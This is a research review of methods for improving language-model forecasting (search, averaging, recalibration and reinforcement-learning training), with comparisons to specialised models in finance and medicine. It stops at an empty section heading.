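A search pipeline can fix its queries at the start, as in the 2024 system, or use adaptive search, in which the model chooses each query after reading earlier results. Alur and colleagues compared the two in a backtest of o3 on ForecastBench, using two unnamed commercial search services.

| Search service | Fixed queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Service B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
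| Service A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

Without search, the score was 0.1230. Adaptive search improved it by about 0.003 with either service, and switching from service B to service A improved it by about 0.004 with either method. So a general-purpose product built by others contributed slightly more than the design of the search procedure. Service A returned direct answers to questions, and Alur and colleagues suspect that the web pages from service B contained less relevant information.

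The total gain of 0.009 looks small next to the 0.020 that GPT-4 gained from news in 2024, but many ForecastBench questions are about data series such as temperatures and share prices. On 76 questions from prediction markets, adaptive search improved the model's score from 0.116 to 0.085. Plain models improved by 0.036 a year on ForecastBench's market questions, so this gain of 0.031 equals about ten months of progress, although the small sample makes that figure very uncertain. Giving the model the market price instead of search improved its score to 0.103. With both, it scored 0.075, better than the market price itself, which scored 0.096.

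The largest effect came from a live test in August 2025. On 64 prediction markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than always answering 50%. The test was extreme because o3's training data had ended more than a year earlier and the markets were about to close, when recent news is most useful. On 1,750 markets that were still open, Alur and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the market price, which was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without.

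Leakage could also explain some of the gain from search in the backtests. Alur and colleagues had a model look for leaks, checked 502 of its verdicts by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained one. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspected leaks, the score worsened by only 0.0007, so leakage probably doesn't explain the gain for o3. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored better in the same system than every other model they tested. They then found that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

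Metaculus ran bots with different search services in three live tournaments in 2025 and found that no service did significantly or consistently better than the others. This doesn't contradict the backtest, because a difference of 0.004 would be very hard to detect in a tournament.

Stronger models still need recent news, but they may be able to find it without a hand-designed search process. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a November 2025 blog post by the builder of a tournament bot, tested this on 30 open Metaculus questions. It compared several versions of the bot's scaffold with a single call to the same model, GPT-5-mini, which did its own searching. Running three researchers instead of one made no detectable difference. The single call agreed with the community forecast significantly better than the most elaborate scaffold did, and a single call to GPT-5.1 agreed more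 closely still. The author suggests that splitting the work into stages used to help because models couldn't handle much text at once, but now stops the model from researching and forecasting together.

This was a small test of one hobbyist's scaffold. It also used the community forecast as the correct answer, which a model with web search might find online. The winning bots in recent tournaments suggest that better scaffolds help. But Metaculus's plain bots in those tournaments mostly used a fixed news feed, and in fall 2025 a Metaculus bot that chose its own searches finished four places above the best one with the fixed feed. Part of the nine-month lead may therefore come from adaptive search, which AI companies now build into their general products.

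### Averaging

Averaging several forecasts improves the Brier score by an amount that is easy to calculate. If o is the outcome, pᵢ is each forecast and p̄ is their mean, then

mean of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average score of the individual forecasts, and the first term on the right is the score of their mean. The difference is the variance of the forecasts. For the runs at 6%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 40% on the OpenAI question, the average score is 0.042 and the score of the mean is 0.028. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by about 0.015, mostly because of the outlier at 40%.

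If the runs are independent, averaging five removes 80% of the variance between them and averaging ten removes 90%. Consistent with this, Alur and colleagues found in a backtest on 1,610 forecasts that accuracy improved sharply up to five runs and only slightly after that. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, a single o3 run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. That gain of 0.004 implies that a typical run was about 7 percentage points from the model's average answer, and that further runs would improve the score by at most about another 0.0005. The median and trimmed mean did about as well as the mean.

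Averaging can't remove errors that all the runs share. In the blog author's test, five forecasts based on the same research were barely better than one. Better search may also leave less variation for averaging to remove. Metaculus cites a test by Berman in which iterative search reduced from 21% to 6% the share of cases where a supervisor had to settle a large disagreement.

Using different models might help with shared errors. If each model's errors have variance σ² and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models has an error variance of

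σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With four models, this is 0.85σ² if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.55σ² if it is 0.4. A somewhat weaker model can therefore improve the average if its mistakes are different enough. For this reason, the builder of nostreambot added xAI's Grok to a set of other companies' models. Mantic's best combination in its own experiments used four models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, one of which Mantic had trained further. Metaculus notes that Mantic had not used this combination live.

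There is little direct evidence that mixing models helps. In the 2024 backtest, GPT-4 alone scored 0.186, the version with extra training scored 0.182, and the two together scored 0.179, but both came from the same company. In spring 2026, some small teams of bots did better than the top bot alone, but their members differed in their scaffolds as well as their models, so the gain may not have come from mixing models. Having one model play several personalities doesn't seem to be a substitute, since two small Metaculus experiments found little or no benefit.

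Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster uses a more elaborate alternative to averaging, a supervisor that runs its own searches. The supervisor attaches a confidence level to its revised forecast, and the system uses the simple mean unless that confidence is high. In the ForecastBench backtest, this method scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the mean. A supervisor without search scored 0.1168, and one that had to choose one of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191.

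The supervisor's advantage of 0.0015 over the mean may be noise. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single o3 run on this benchmark, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by 0.0017. On the harder set of 1,610 forecasts, the system scored 0.1258 with the supervisor and 0.1242 without it. Simple averaging seems to provide most of the benefit with much less effort.

Averaging can also make a scaffold useful when it is less accurate than the market. On those 1,610 forecasts, the market price scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. The best weight for the AI was about a third, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Such systems may therefore add something to the market price, even though Dominus found that no ForecastBench entry was significantly better than the market after correction. However, this was a backtest, and Alur and colleagues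 didn't test whether averaging the market price with plain o3's forecasts would also have improved on the market.

### Recalibration

As a formula, Platt scaling converts a forecast p into

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a ln(p / (1 − p)) + b]))

When b is zero and a is greater than 1, the correction moves every forecast away from 50%. The AIA Forecaster sets a to √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.405. Multiplying by √3 gives 0.702, which corresponds to a forecast of 67%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.110. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.360 to 0.447. The correction therefore improves the average score only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time.

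Alur and colleagues think models' forecasts are often too cautious because the models are trained to be assistants. When asked whether a swimming world record would survive another month, o3 calculated a weekly risk of about 0.13% but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Correcting the forecast with Platt scaling would raise it to 99.8%. Their other example is less convincing. o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, after estimating that it had risen in about 61% of past months. That forecast looks reasonable, and the correction would have moved it further from 50% without any new evidence.

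Averages can be too cautious even if the individual forecasts are not. If two forecasters have different evidence for an event and each gives it 70%, the average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should usually go higher. This applies to human forecasts too. Alur and colleagues found that the best multiplier for the superforecasters' median was 1.72, almost the same as the one they used for their AI.

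In the ForecastBench backtest, Platt scaling brought the score to 0.1076. The gain is 0.006 if it was applied to the simple mean and 0.005 if it was applied to the supervisor's forecast, but the published results don't show which. Alur and colleagues took the multiplier from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to these questions. When they instead fitted the correction to the questions from the 2024 study, the score was 0.1104, which suggests that the right correction varies between question sets.

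Metaculus had a larger gain, 0.016, from recalibrating live yes-or-no forecasts from early 2025, though its gain on multiple-choice questions was only 0.005. The forecasts came from many different bots, some of them probably poorly calibrated, so recalibration should help a carefully built system less. Halawi and colleagues tried two other recalibration methods and found no improvement, because their system was already well calibrated.

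Applying Platt scaling to only one side of a comparison can also change which side wins. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (Phan, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) claimed that an AI system had beaten the human crowd in a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. According to Metaculus, the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better), while the system scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it. The system was therefore ahead only after a correction that the crowd's forecasts had not received. Halawi later reported informally that the result did not replicate on other questions, and critics suspected that the system's search had leaked answers. The claim of superhuman forecasting doesn't hold up, but the gain of 0.0065 from Platt scaling is close to the AIA Forecaster's.

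Recalibration may still be needed as general models improve, because calibration improves less reliably than knowledge. But the right multiplier may change with each model. If a new model's 90% forecasts are already calibrated, multiplying their log-odds by √3 raises them to 98% and worsens the expected score from 0.090 to 0.096. The correction is useful but has to be refitted, which takes a set of resolved questions and a few lines of code, so it hardly needs a grant.

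### The same scaffold on different models

Alur and colleagues also ran their system, without the supervisor, on several models in the same backtest of 1,610 forecasts. GPT-4o scored 0.149, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.146, GPT-5 0.141, o3 0.124 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.120, although Claude may have known some of the answers. Without the scaffold, o3 scored 0.132, which was still better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored with it. The scaffold improved o3's score by only 0.008.

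A live result from early 2025 is similar. Metaculus reported that a hobbyist's bot using only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came 8th, far above the plain GPT-4o bot but behind plain o1. So scaffolding improved GPT-4o's results a great deal, but not enough to match the newer o1.

Moving a scaffold to a new model can make forecasts worse. GPT-5 is more capable than o3 in general but scored much worse in the same system, perhaps because Alur and colleagues had developed the system around o3, or because o3 is unusually good at forecasting. Automatically upgrading from o3 to GPT-5 would have worsened the system's score by 0.017, about twice the improvement the scaffold had given o3. Alur and colleagues published a score without the scaffold only for o3, so their results don't show whether the scaffold's gain grows or shrinks as models improve.

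| Component | Gain (Brier points unless stated) | Model generation | Evidence of durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | None reliable (backtest, 100 questions) | GPT-4o to o1 | No reliable gain with o1 either |
| Optimised prompt | +6.5 points against the community forecast (230 open questions); −2 points live (about 350 questions) | GPT-4.1 | Helped other OpenAI models, hurt Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 |
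| News search | 0.020 (backtest, 914 questions); 0.009 (backtest, 498); 0.26 (live, 64) | GPT-4; o3; o3 | Still helped o3, more than a year after the GPT-4 test |
| Adaptive instead of fixed queries | 0.003 (backtest, 498 questions) | o3 | GPT-5-mini's own search beat one hobbyist's scaffold (30 questions) |
| Averaging ten runs | 0.004 (backtest, 498 questions) | o3 | |
| Mixing model families | | | |
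| Supervisor with search, compared with averaging | 0.0015 (backtest, 498 questions); none on a harder set (1,610 forecasts) | o3 | |
| Platt scaling | 0.005 to 0.006 (backtest, 498 questions); 0.016 (live forecasts, corrected afterwards) | o3; bots from early 2025 | Similar gain in a 2024 system, but needs refitting |

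## Training models to forecast

The tests of prompts, search and averaging did not change the model itself, except that Halawi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 extra training. They had it write many forecasts, used the outcomes to select the good ones, and trained it to imitate the reasoning behind them. Most developers have since moved to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to how well its own forecasts score. Small models trained this way have matched much larger ones in several experiments, but it is much less clear that the same training would improve the best general models.

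### From old news to a reward

Training a model to forecast requires thousands of questions with known answers, more than people write. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up to three questions about each of 248,321 news articles. A typical question, generated from a later article, was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model checked that the article settled the answer and picked the best question from each article. It then rewrote any wording that gave the answer away, because more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 remained.

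The filtering made a large difference. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

The developer then hides later information from the model, as in a backtest. Chandak and colleagues gave their model only news articles published at least a month before the question resolved, taken from an archive of monthly snapshots.

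Next, the model forecasts the same question several times, and the developer scores each forecast against the outcome to set its reward. Developers usually then train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much training strengthens or weakens the reasoning that led to that forecast.

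Suppose a model answers the question about OpenAI's S-1 four times, with forecasts of 6%, 12%, 15% and 40%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the answer is No, the rewards are −0.0036, −0.0144, −0.0225 and −0.1600, which average −0.0501. The first forecast's advantage, its reward minus the average, is about +0.047.

| Forecast | Advantage if No | Advantage if Yes | Average if the true chance is 12% | The same average, after dividing by the spread |
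|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | +0.047 | −0.198 | +0.017 | +0.52 |
| 12% | +0.036 | −0.089 | +0.021 | +0.44 |
| 15% | +0.028 | −0.037 | +0.020 | +0.36 |
| 40% | −0.110 | +0.325 | −0.058 | −1.32 |

When the answer to a single question is No, a 6% forecast scores better than a 12% forecast, even if the true chance of Yes was 12%. Over many similar questions, the 12% forecast scores best on average, but only because each occasional Yes has about three times as much effect as each No.

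The original version of GRPO loses this property because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A Yes and a No then have about the same effect, and the last column shows that the 6% forecast does best. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that such training pushes forecasts toward. The formula divides the true probability of each outcome by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one. For these four forecasts, the target is about 4% instead of 12%.

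Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. When they trained a model with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but that model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese until the researchers added penalties for it.

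### Noisy outcomes

Rewards for forecasting are noisier than rewards for solving maths problems, because an excellent forecast can score badly by chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), an Oxford thesis, measured the effect of this noise using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model received rewards based on the correct answer. For a second copy, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first copy solved about 75% of the problems and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for correct formatting, solved about 67.5%, so the noisy rewards were worse than rewards that carried no information about the answers.

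Levy's models also failed to learn from real outcomes and ended up answering 50% to every question. But Levy used the version of GRPO with the division, and later wrote that this weakened the result.

One way to avoid the noise in outcomes is to train on market prices instead. Levy did this with 512 markets on the prediction site Polymarket. Training improved a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic measure of agreement with the price, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. Leakage of prices into the news summaries can't explain the difference, since only eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the price or something close to it. But this training teaches a model to reproduce the crowd's opinion, including its mistakes, so it is a doubtful way to build a forecaster that improves on the market.

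Another option is to train on each outcome more than once. Ye and colleagues trained their model, AlphaBet, on 1,028 events but asked about most of them on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. Their Brier score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so it runs higher than the scores elsewhere. Training on several dates per event instead of one improved the score from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and 0.017 for those made within three days of the end. Reusing events helps with the limited supply of past outcomes, although it doesn't create new independent ones.

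### Small models against larger ones

The models used for comparison in these experiments have become stronger over time. *LLMs can teach themselves to better predict the future* (2025) describes an earlier method, which trained models to prefer their more accurate forecasts. Using 12,100 Polymarket questions, this method made two 14-billion-parameter models forecast as well as GPT-4o.

Turtel and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. In a backtest on 1,265 later questions, the model before this training scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. One trained version scored 0.192, and another, which averaged seven forecasts, scored 0.190. Only the averaged version was significantly better than o1, and averaging might have helped o1 as well.

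The same trained model made a simulated profit of $52 by betting one share on every question, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can make money despite being less accurate than the market if it is usually on the right side when they disagree. Leaked news would also produce a profit. Turtel and colleagues had o3 look for leaks and removed the affected test questions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

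*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% on 293 Metaculus questions, from 0.247 to 0.179, and by 19% on 500 generated questions, from 0.243 to 0.198. Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the same two sets. These gains are large, but the model had a lot of room to improve, because before this training it barely did better than answering 50% to every question.

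Some answers may also have been in the model's original training data. The developer of Qwen3 has not published a cutoff date, so Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after April 2025, when the model came out. The tests in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, before the release, but a model that had memorized many of the answers should have scored much better than 0.247 before it was trained to forecast.

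Chandak and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on their 52,000 generated questions and about 2,000 from Metaculus. They tested it on 302 questions that asked for a name or a place instead of a yes or no. It beat OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a version of the Brier score, and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, though less often than some other large models. They explain in the post *OpenForecaster* that they compared it with older models so that no model had been trained on more recent events than the others.

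That choice is reasonable, but it shows a general problem with backtests. For a fair test, the comparison model's training data must end before the questions resolve, or it could contain the answers. By the time anyone publishes the result, that model is usually out of date.

Live contests avoid the problem. Lightning Rod's *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* reports that its trained model, Foresight V3, ranked first on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the company's *Prediction Market Betting*, the model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than its rivals. The Prophet Arena result is the best evidence that training can beat recent general models, but it comes from a company that sells the method. Lightning Rod also entered ForecastBench, but Bastani and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the top AI entries there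 were from xAI and Cassi.

### Calibration or judgement?

If training mostly corrects overconfidence, Platt scaling might achieve the same improvement with almost no compute. The published scores allow a rough check. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, measured after grouping forecasts by probability. Its square is the least that miscalibration can add to the Brier score.

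The untrained Qwen3-32B had a calibration error of 0.218 on Metaculus questions. Perfect recalibration would have lowered its Brier score by at least the square of that error, 0.047, taking it from 0.247 to 0.200 or lower without any training. The trained model scored 0.179, so recalibration alone could have provided at least 70% of the gain. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives at least a third. A real correction, fitted to other questions, would do somewhat worse.

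Xu and colleagues call for a direct comparison of training and an external correction, with the same model, data and computing budget for each. *Future-as-Label* compares its trained model only with prompting and averaging.

Better calibration can still be useful outside forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting training also improved calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and science. This suggests that the training made the model's stated confidence more accurate in general, which an AI company might want anyway.

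Ye and colleagues studied how models find evidence separately from how they use it. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that chooses its own searches in a dated news archive, to do both at once. In a backtest on 230 events from March to May 2026, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). They then gave several models without search tools both sets of articles, those GLM-4.5-Air had found before training and those it had found after.

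| Model reading the articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

The articles found after training improved every model's forecasts, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Training improved the forecasts from any given set of articles by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of that 0.06 remained when the models had no articles. This part probably reflects more sensible default probabilities, since it can't come from reading the news better.

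A newer general model seems to have caught up with the model that Ye and colleagues trained to forecast, which was released in July 2025. In the table, GPT-5.6 Terra, which they did not train, did slightly better with the articles found before training than the trained model did with the articles it found itself. The difference is small, and Terra may know more about recent events, since it also did best with no articles.

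Scaffolding also provided much of the same gain. A scaffold that has the model keep and revise a written set of beliefs improved untrained GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.671 (lower is better). Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' training method to the same model, and its score worsened to 0.765. That method trains a model on articles someone else has selected, and afterwards the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. On FutureX, another set of questions, the method improved the score from 0.612 to 0.583, but AlphaBet's training improved it further, to 0.528.

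### When evidence is thin

Small trained models compare best with larger models when all of them have little information. Levy's models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both had short news summaries. Longer summaries helped the small models somewhat and Claude much more. On the short summaries, Levy's models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up at about the same level, although the larger two had started well ahead. This suggests the short summaries limited all three.

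The same effect may explain a result in which a small model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it choose its own searches. The model uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. On 265 later questions, it scored 0.254 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better.

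Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, better than either model, and the market price did better still at 0.189. The difference between the two models is also tiny. Over 265 questions it adds up to about 0.5, less than the 0.6 difference on a single question where one model assigns the correct answer a probability of 80% and the other assigns it 20%.

Both models could search at most three times per question, and filters removed any page that might contain later information. In one published transcript, the filters blocked both pages the model tried to open about a possible US-Iran meeting in June 2026, so it reasoned mostly from events in 2018 and 2024. The filters make leakage less likely, but they also remove material that a stronger model could use.

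The experiment does show a practical benefit. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model went from answering 79% of the questions to answering nearly all of them. It also cost about 1 cent per question, compared with 24 cents for Opus 4.5. A user with thousands of questions may care more about that saving than about a small difference in accuracy.

### Mantic's trained model as a team member

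Mantic ran a test that provides much better evidence. Its forecaster had come fourth in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup using general models without extra training. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), Mantic described training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Mantic's research agents prepared a briefing for each question. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and weighted them, and software calculated the probability from the weighted scenarios.

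Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast and backtested it on questions from the Q2 2025 bot tournament. It used Metaculus's baseline score, which gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. This gain is like raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 65% to 69%. On the peer-score scale, it would be about 5 points, or five to six months of general progress. But the trained model's lead over the best plain model was close to zero, because gpt-oss-120b had started behind.

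Training worked less well without the briefings and scenario tools. It added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the level of the untrained model that had them.

Part of the 7-point gain in this backtest may come from leakage, because the training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from spring 2025. Mantic made sure that the rival models' knowledge ended before the tournament, but training questions about later events may have taught its own model how some of the spring's disputes turned out. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by starting their test after the last training question had resolved. Mantic doesn't describe a similar separation.

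The trained model was more clearly useful in combination with others. The best average of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 hurt the average most, followed by removing the trained model. The other models were easy to replace because they made similar forecasts.

How different a weaker model's mistakes must be to improve an average depends on how much weaker it is. Suppose the best model's errors have a standard deviation of σ₁, a weaker model's errors have a standard deviation of σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If neither model is biased, giving the weaker one some weight helps whenever

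ρ < σ₁ / σ₂

A model with errors 10% larger than the best model's is still worth including in an ensemble if the correlation between the two models' errors is below 0.91. Training a model to forecast may therefore be useful because it makes the model's errors different from those of other models, even when it doesn't make the model the best.

But Mantic seems to have chosen the weights using the same questions it used to measure the benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. And xAI's Grok 4, an ordinary general model, contributed even more variety. A builder might get much of the benefit by adding whichever new model disagrees most with the current ones.

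### Training a frontier model

None of these experiments applied reinforcement learning to the strongest general model of its time. In most cases, the strongest model used for comparison was also out of date.

| Trained model | Published by | Main rival | Result | A newer model already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | o1 | Ahead | o3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 7B | Levy, thesis of October 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ahead with short summaries | GPT-5 |
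| Qwen3-8B | Chandak and colleagues, December 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Ahead on the Brier score | GPT-5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Turtel and colleagues, January 2026 | Qwen3-235B | Ahead | GPT-5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mantic with Thinking Machines, March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | About level | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Ye and colleagues, autumn 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About level | GPT-5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Afifi and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About level | GPT-5.6 |

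The method has kept working on newer base models, but the trained models usually only match a recent general model. This may be because the evidence in the prompt limits every model, as Levy suspects. In that case, a frontier model is already near the limit and training would add little. Or the trained models may be held back by their small size, in which case the same training could take a frontier model well past its current level.

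Weaker models may gain more from training. Chandak and colleagues saw their largest improvement, 25 percentage points of accuracy, in Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that had not been through reinforcement learning before. Some of that improvement may therefore be a general benefit of reinforcement learning, which newer models already have. In the closest precedent with a frontier model, Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 and improved the Brier score by only 0.007, but they used a different method and far less data.

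Mantic named Kimi K2.5, a stronger open model, as a possible next step. In the test by Ye and colleagues, untrained Kimi K2.5 scored 0.663, compared with 0.731 for GLM-4.5-Air, so it would be harder to improve. An AI company could go further by making three copies of its best model, training one on forecasting questions, fitting a statistical correction to the second, and leaving the third unchanged. Testing all three with the same search tools and live questions would show what training adds at the frontier. Outside researchers can't easily do this because companies keep the weights of their best models private. Some companies may already have done it, since ForecastBench allows trained models and xAI has entered it.

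### What can outlast the model

The trained weights are the part most likely to become obsolete, because developers have a reason to retrain whenever a new base model comes out. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed question set also loses value once new models have training data that covers the same period.

A question generator stays useful longer because it can run on this month's news. It also improves as general models do. Chandak and colleagues got a usable question from 21% of articles with DeepSeek-V3, and from 41% with o4-mini, a stronger model, at about ten times the cost. However, the o4-mini questions came from a single newspaper and went through slightly different checks. The result supports Finnveden's expectation that better models would make question generation easier. That is a reason for a funder to pay for maintaining a generator instead of building an elaborate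 one now.

Dated news archives may be the most durable product of dedicated forecasting work. A missing month is hard to replace because nobody can now record what was online last March. Common Crawl, a public web archive, already publishes the monthly snapshots that Chandak and colleagues used, but Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets have blocked it from collecting their articles. Funding licences to those articles would therefore add more than funding another copy of the public archive.

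Training environments combine questions, dated search tools and scoring in reusable software. Afifi and colleagues released theirs, so any developer can use it with a new model. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live version, in which a model researches open questions and gets its reward when they resolve. That removes most of the need for leak filters, but the developer has to wait for each outcome. Simple findings about method can also remain useful for new models. For example, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation takes almost no work and applies to any model trained with GRPO on uncertain outcomes.

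A developer with an up-to-date archive and generator could retrain each new small open model for very little money. Levy trained models of up to 7 billion parameters in two to three hours on a single data-centre chip. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more.

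## Specialised systems in medicine, finance and programming

Companies in finance and medicine trained their own language models in 2023, and OpenAI built a system for programming contests in 2024. General models have since overtaken all three kinds, as the bitter lesson predicts. The published scores show roughly how long each system stayed ahead.

### Finance

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced a language model with 50 billion parameters. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe training it on about half financial and half general text. They compared it with three open general models on five public tests, which included tasks such as judging whether a sentence is good news for investors and answering questions about company accounts. BloombergGPT came first on four tests and averaged 62.5 out of 100, compared with 54.4 for the next best model.

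OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. That summer, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran it on the same five tests, and its best scores averaged about 79. On questions about company accounts, which require arithmetic, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT scored higher only at identifying the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, by 61 to 57.

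BloombergGPT was therefore probably never better than the best general model. It seemed ahead because it was compared with weaker models, a problem shared by many experiments in training forecasters. But Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better partly because it was larger, and their comparison doesn't show what Bloomberg's data would have added to a model of GPT-4's size.

Some much smaller models still outperformed GPT-4. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 95 on classifying headlines after training on that task alone, compared with 86 for GPT-4. An even older statistical method scored 83 at finding names after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general text. So narrow training worked well only when the training examples closely matched the task.

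### Medicine

Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal et al., 2023) attributes the score to a combination of a better base model, training on medical data and new prompting methods. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in its prompt.

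Six months later, a scaffold called Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe three steps:

1. Find the five training questions most similar to the new one.
2. Show GPT-4 those questions with step-by-step explanations that it wrote earlier, leaving out any explanation that led to a wrong answer.
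3. Ask the new question five times with the answer options in a different order, and take the most common answer.

Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine, despite the name. It improved GPT-4's scores by 7.3 points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, and by 7.1 points on the medical tests. GPT-4's own explanations worked better than ones written by clinical experts (86.9% compared with 83.8%). Med-PaLM 2, the specialised model, lost its lead because someone worked out how to use GPT-4, a slightly older general model, properly, and they could have done so months earlier.

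General models with simple prompts took longer to pass Med-PaLM 2. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o still scored below it, at 84.4%. A month later OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained to reason step by step. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 96.0% with a simple prompt. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because o1-preview also scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7% on that exam.

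The 2024 paper also roughly shows how the scaffold's value declined. Medprompt had removed almost half of GPT-4's errors on MedQA, compared with a five-example prompt. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%, removing about a third of the errors. With o1-preview, the worked examples made answers worse, and a more detailed description of the task helped only slightly, but combining several answers still improved the score on every benchmark.

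Models now learn in training to reason step by step, which had been the most valuable part of Medprompt, but averaging remained useful. The forecasting tests fit this pattern, since averaging ten runs still helped o3 but nobody found a prompt that reliably improved o1.

### Programming

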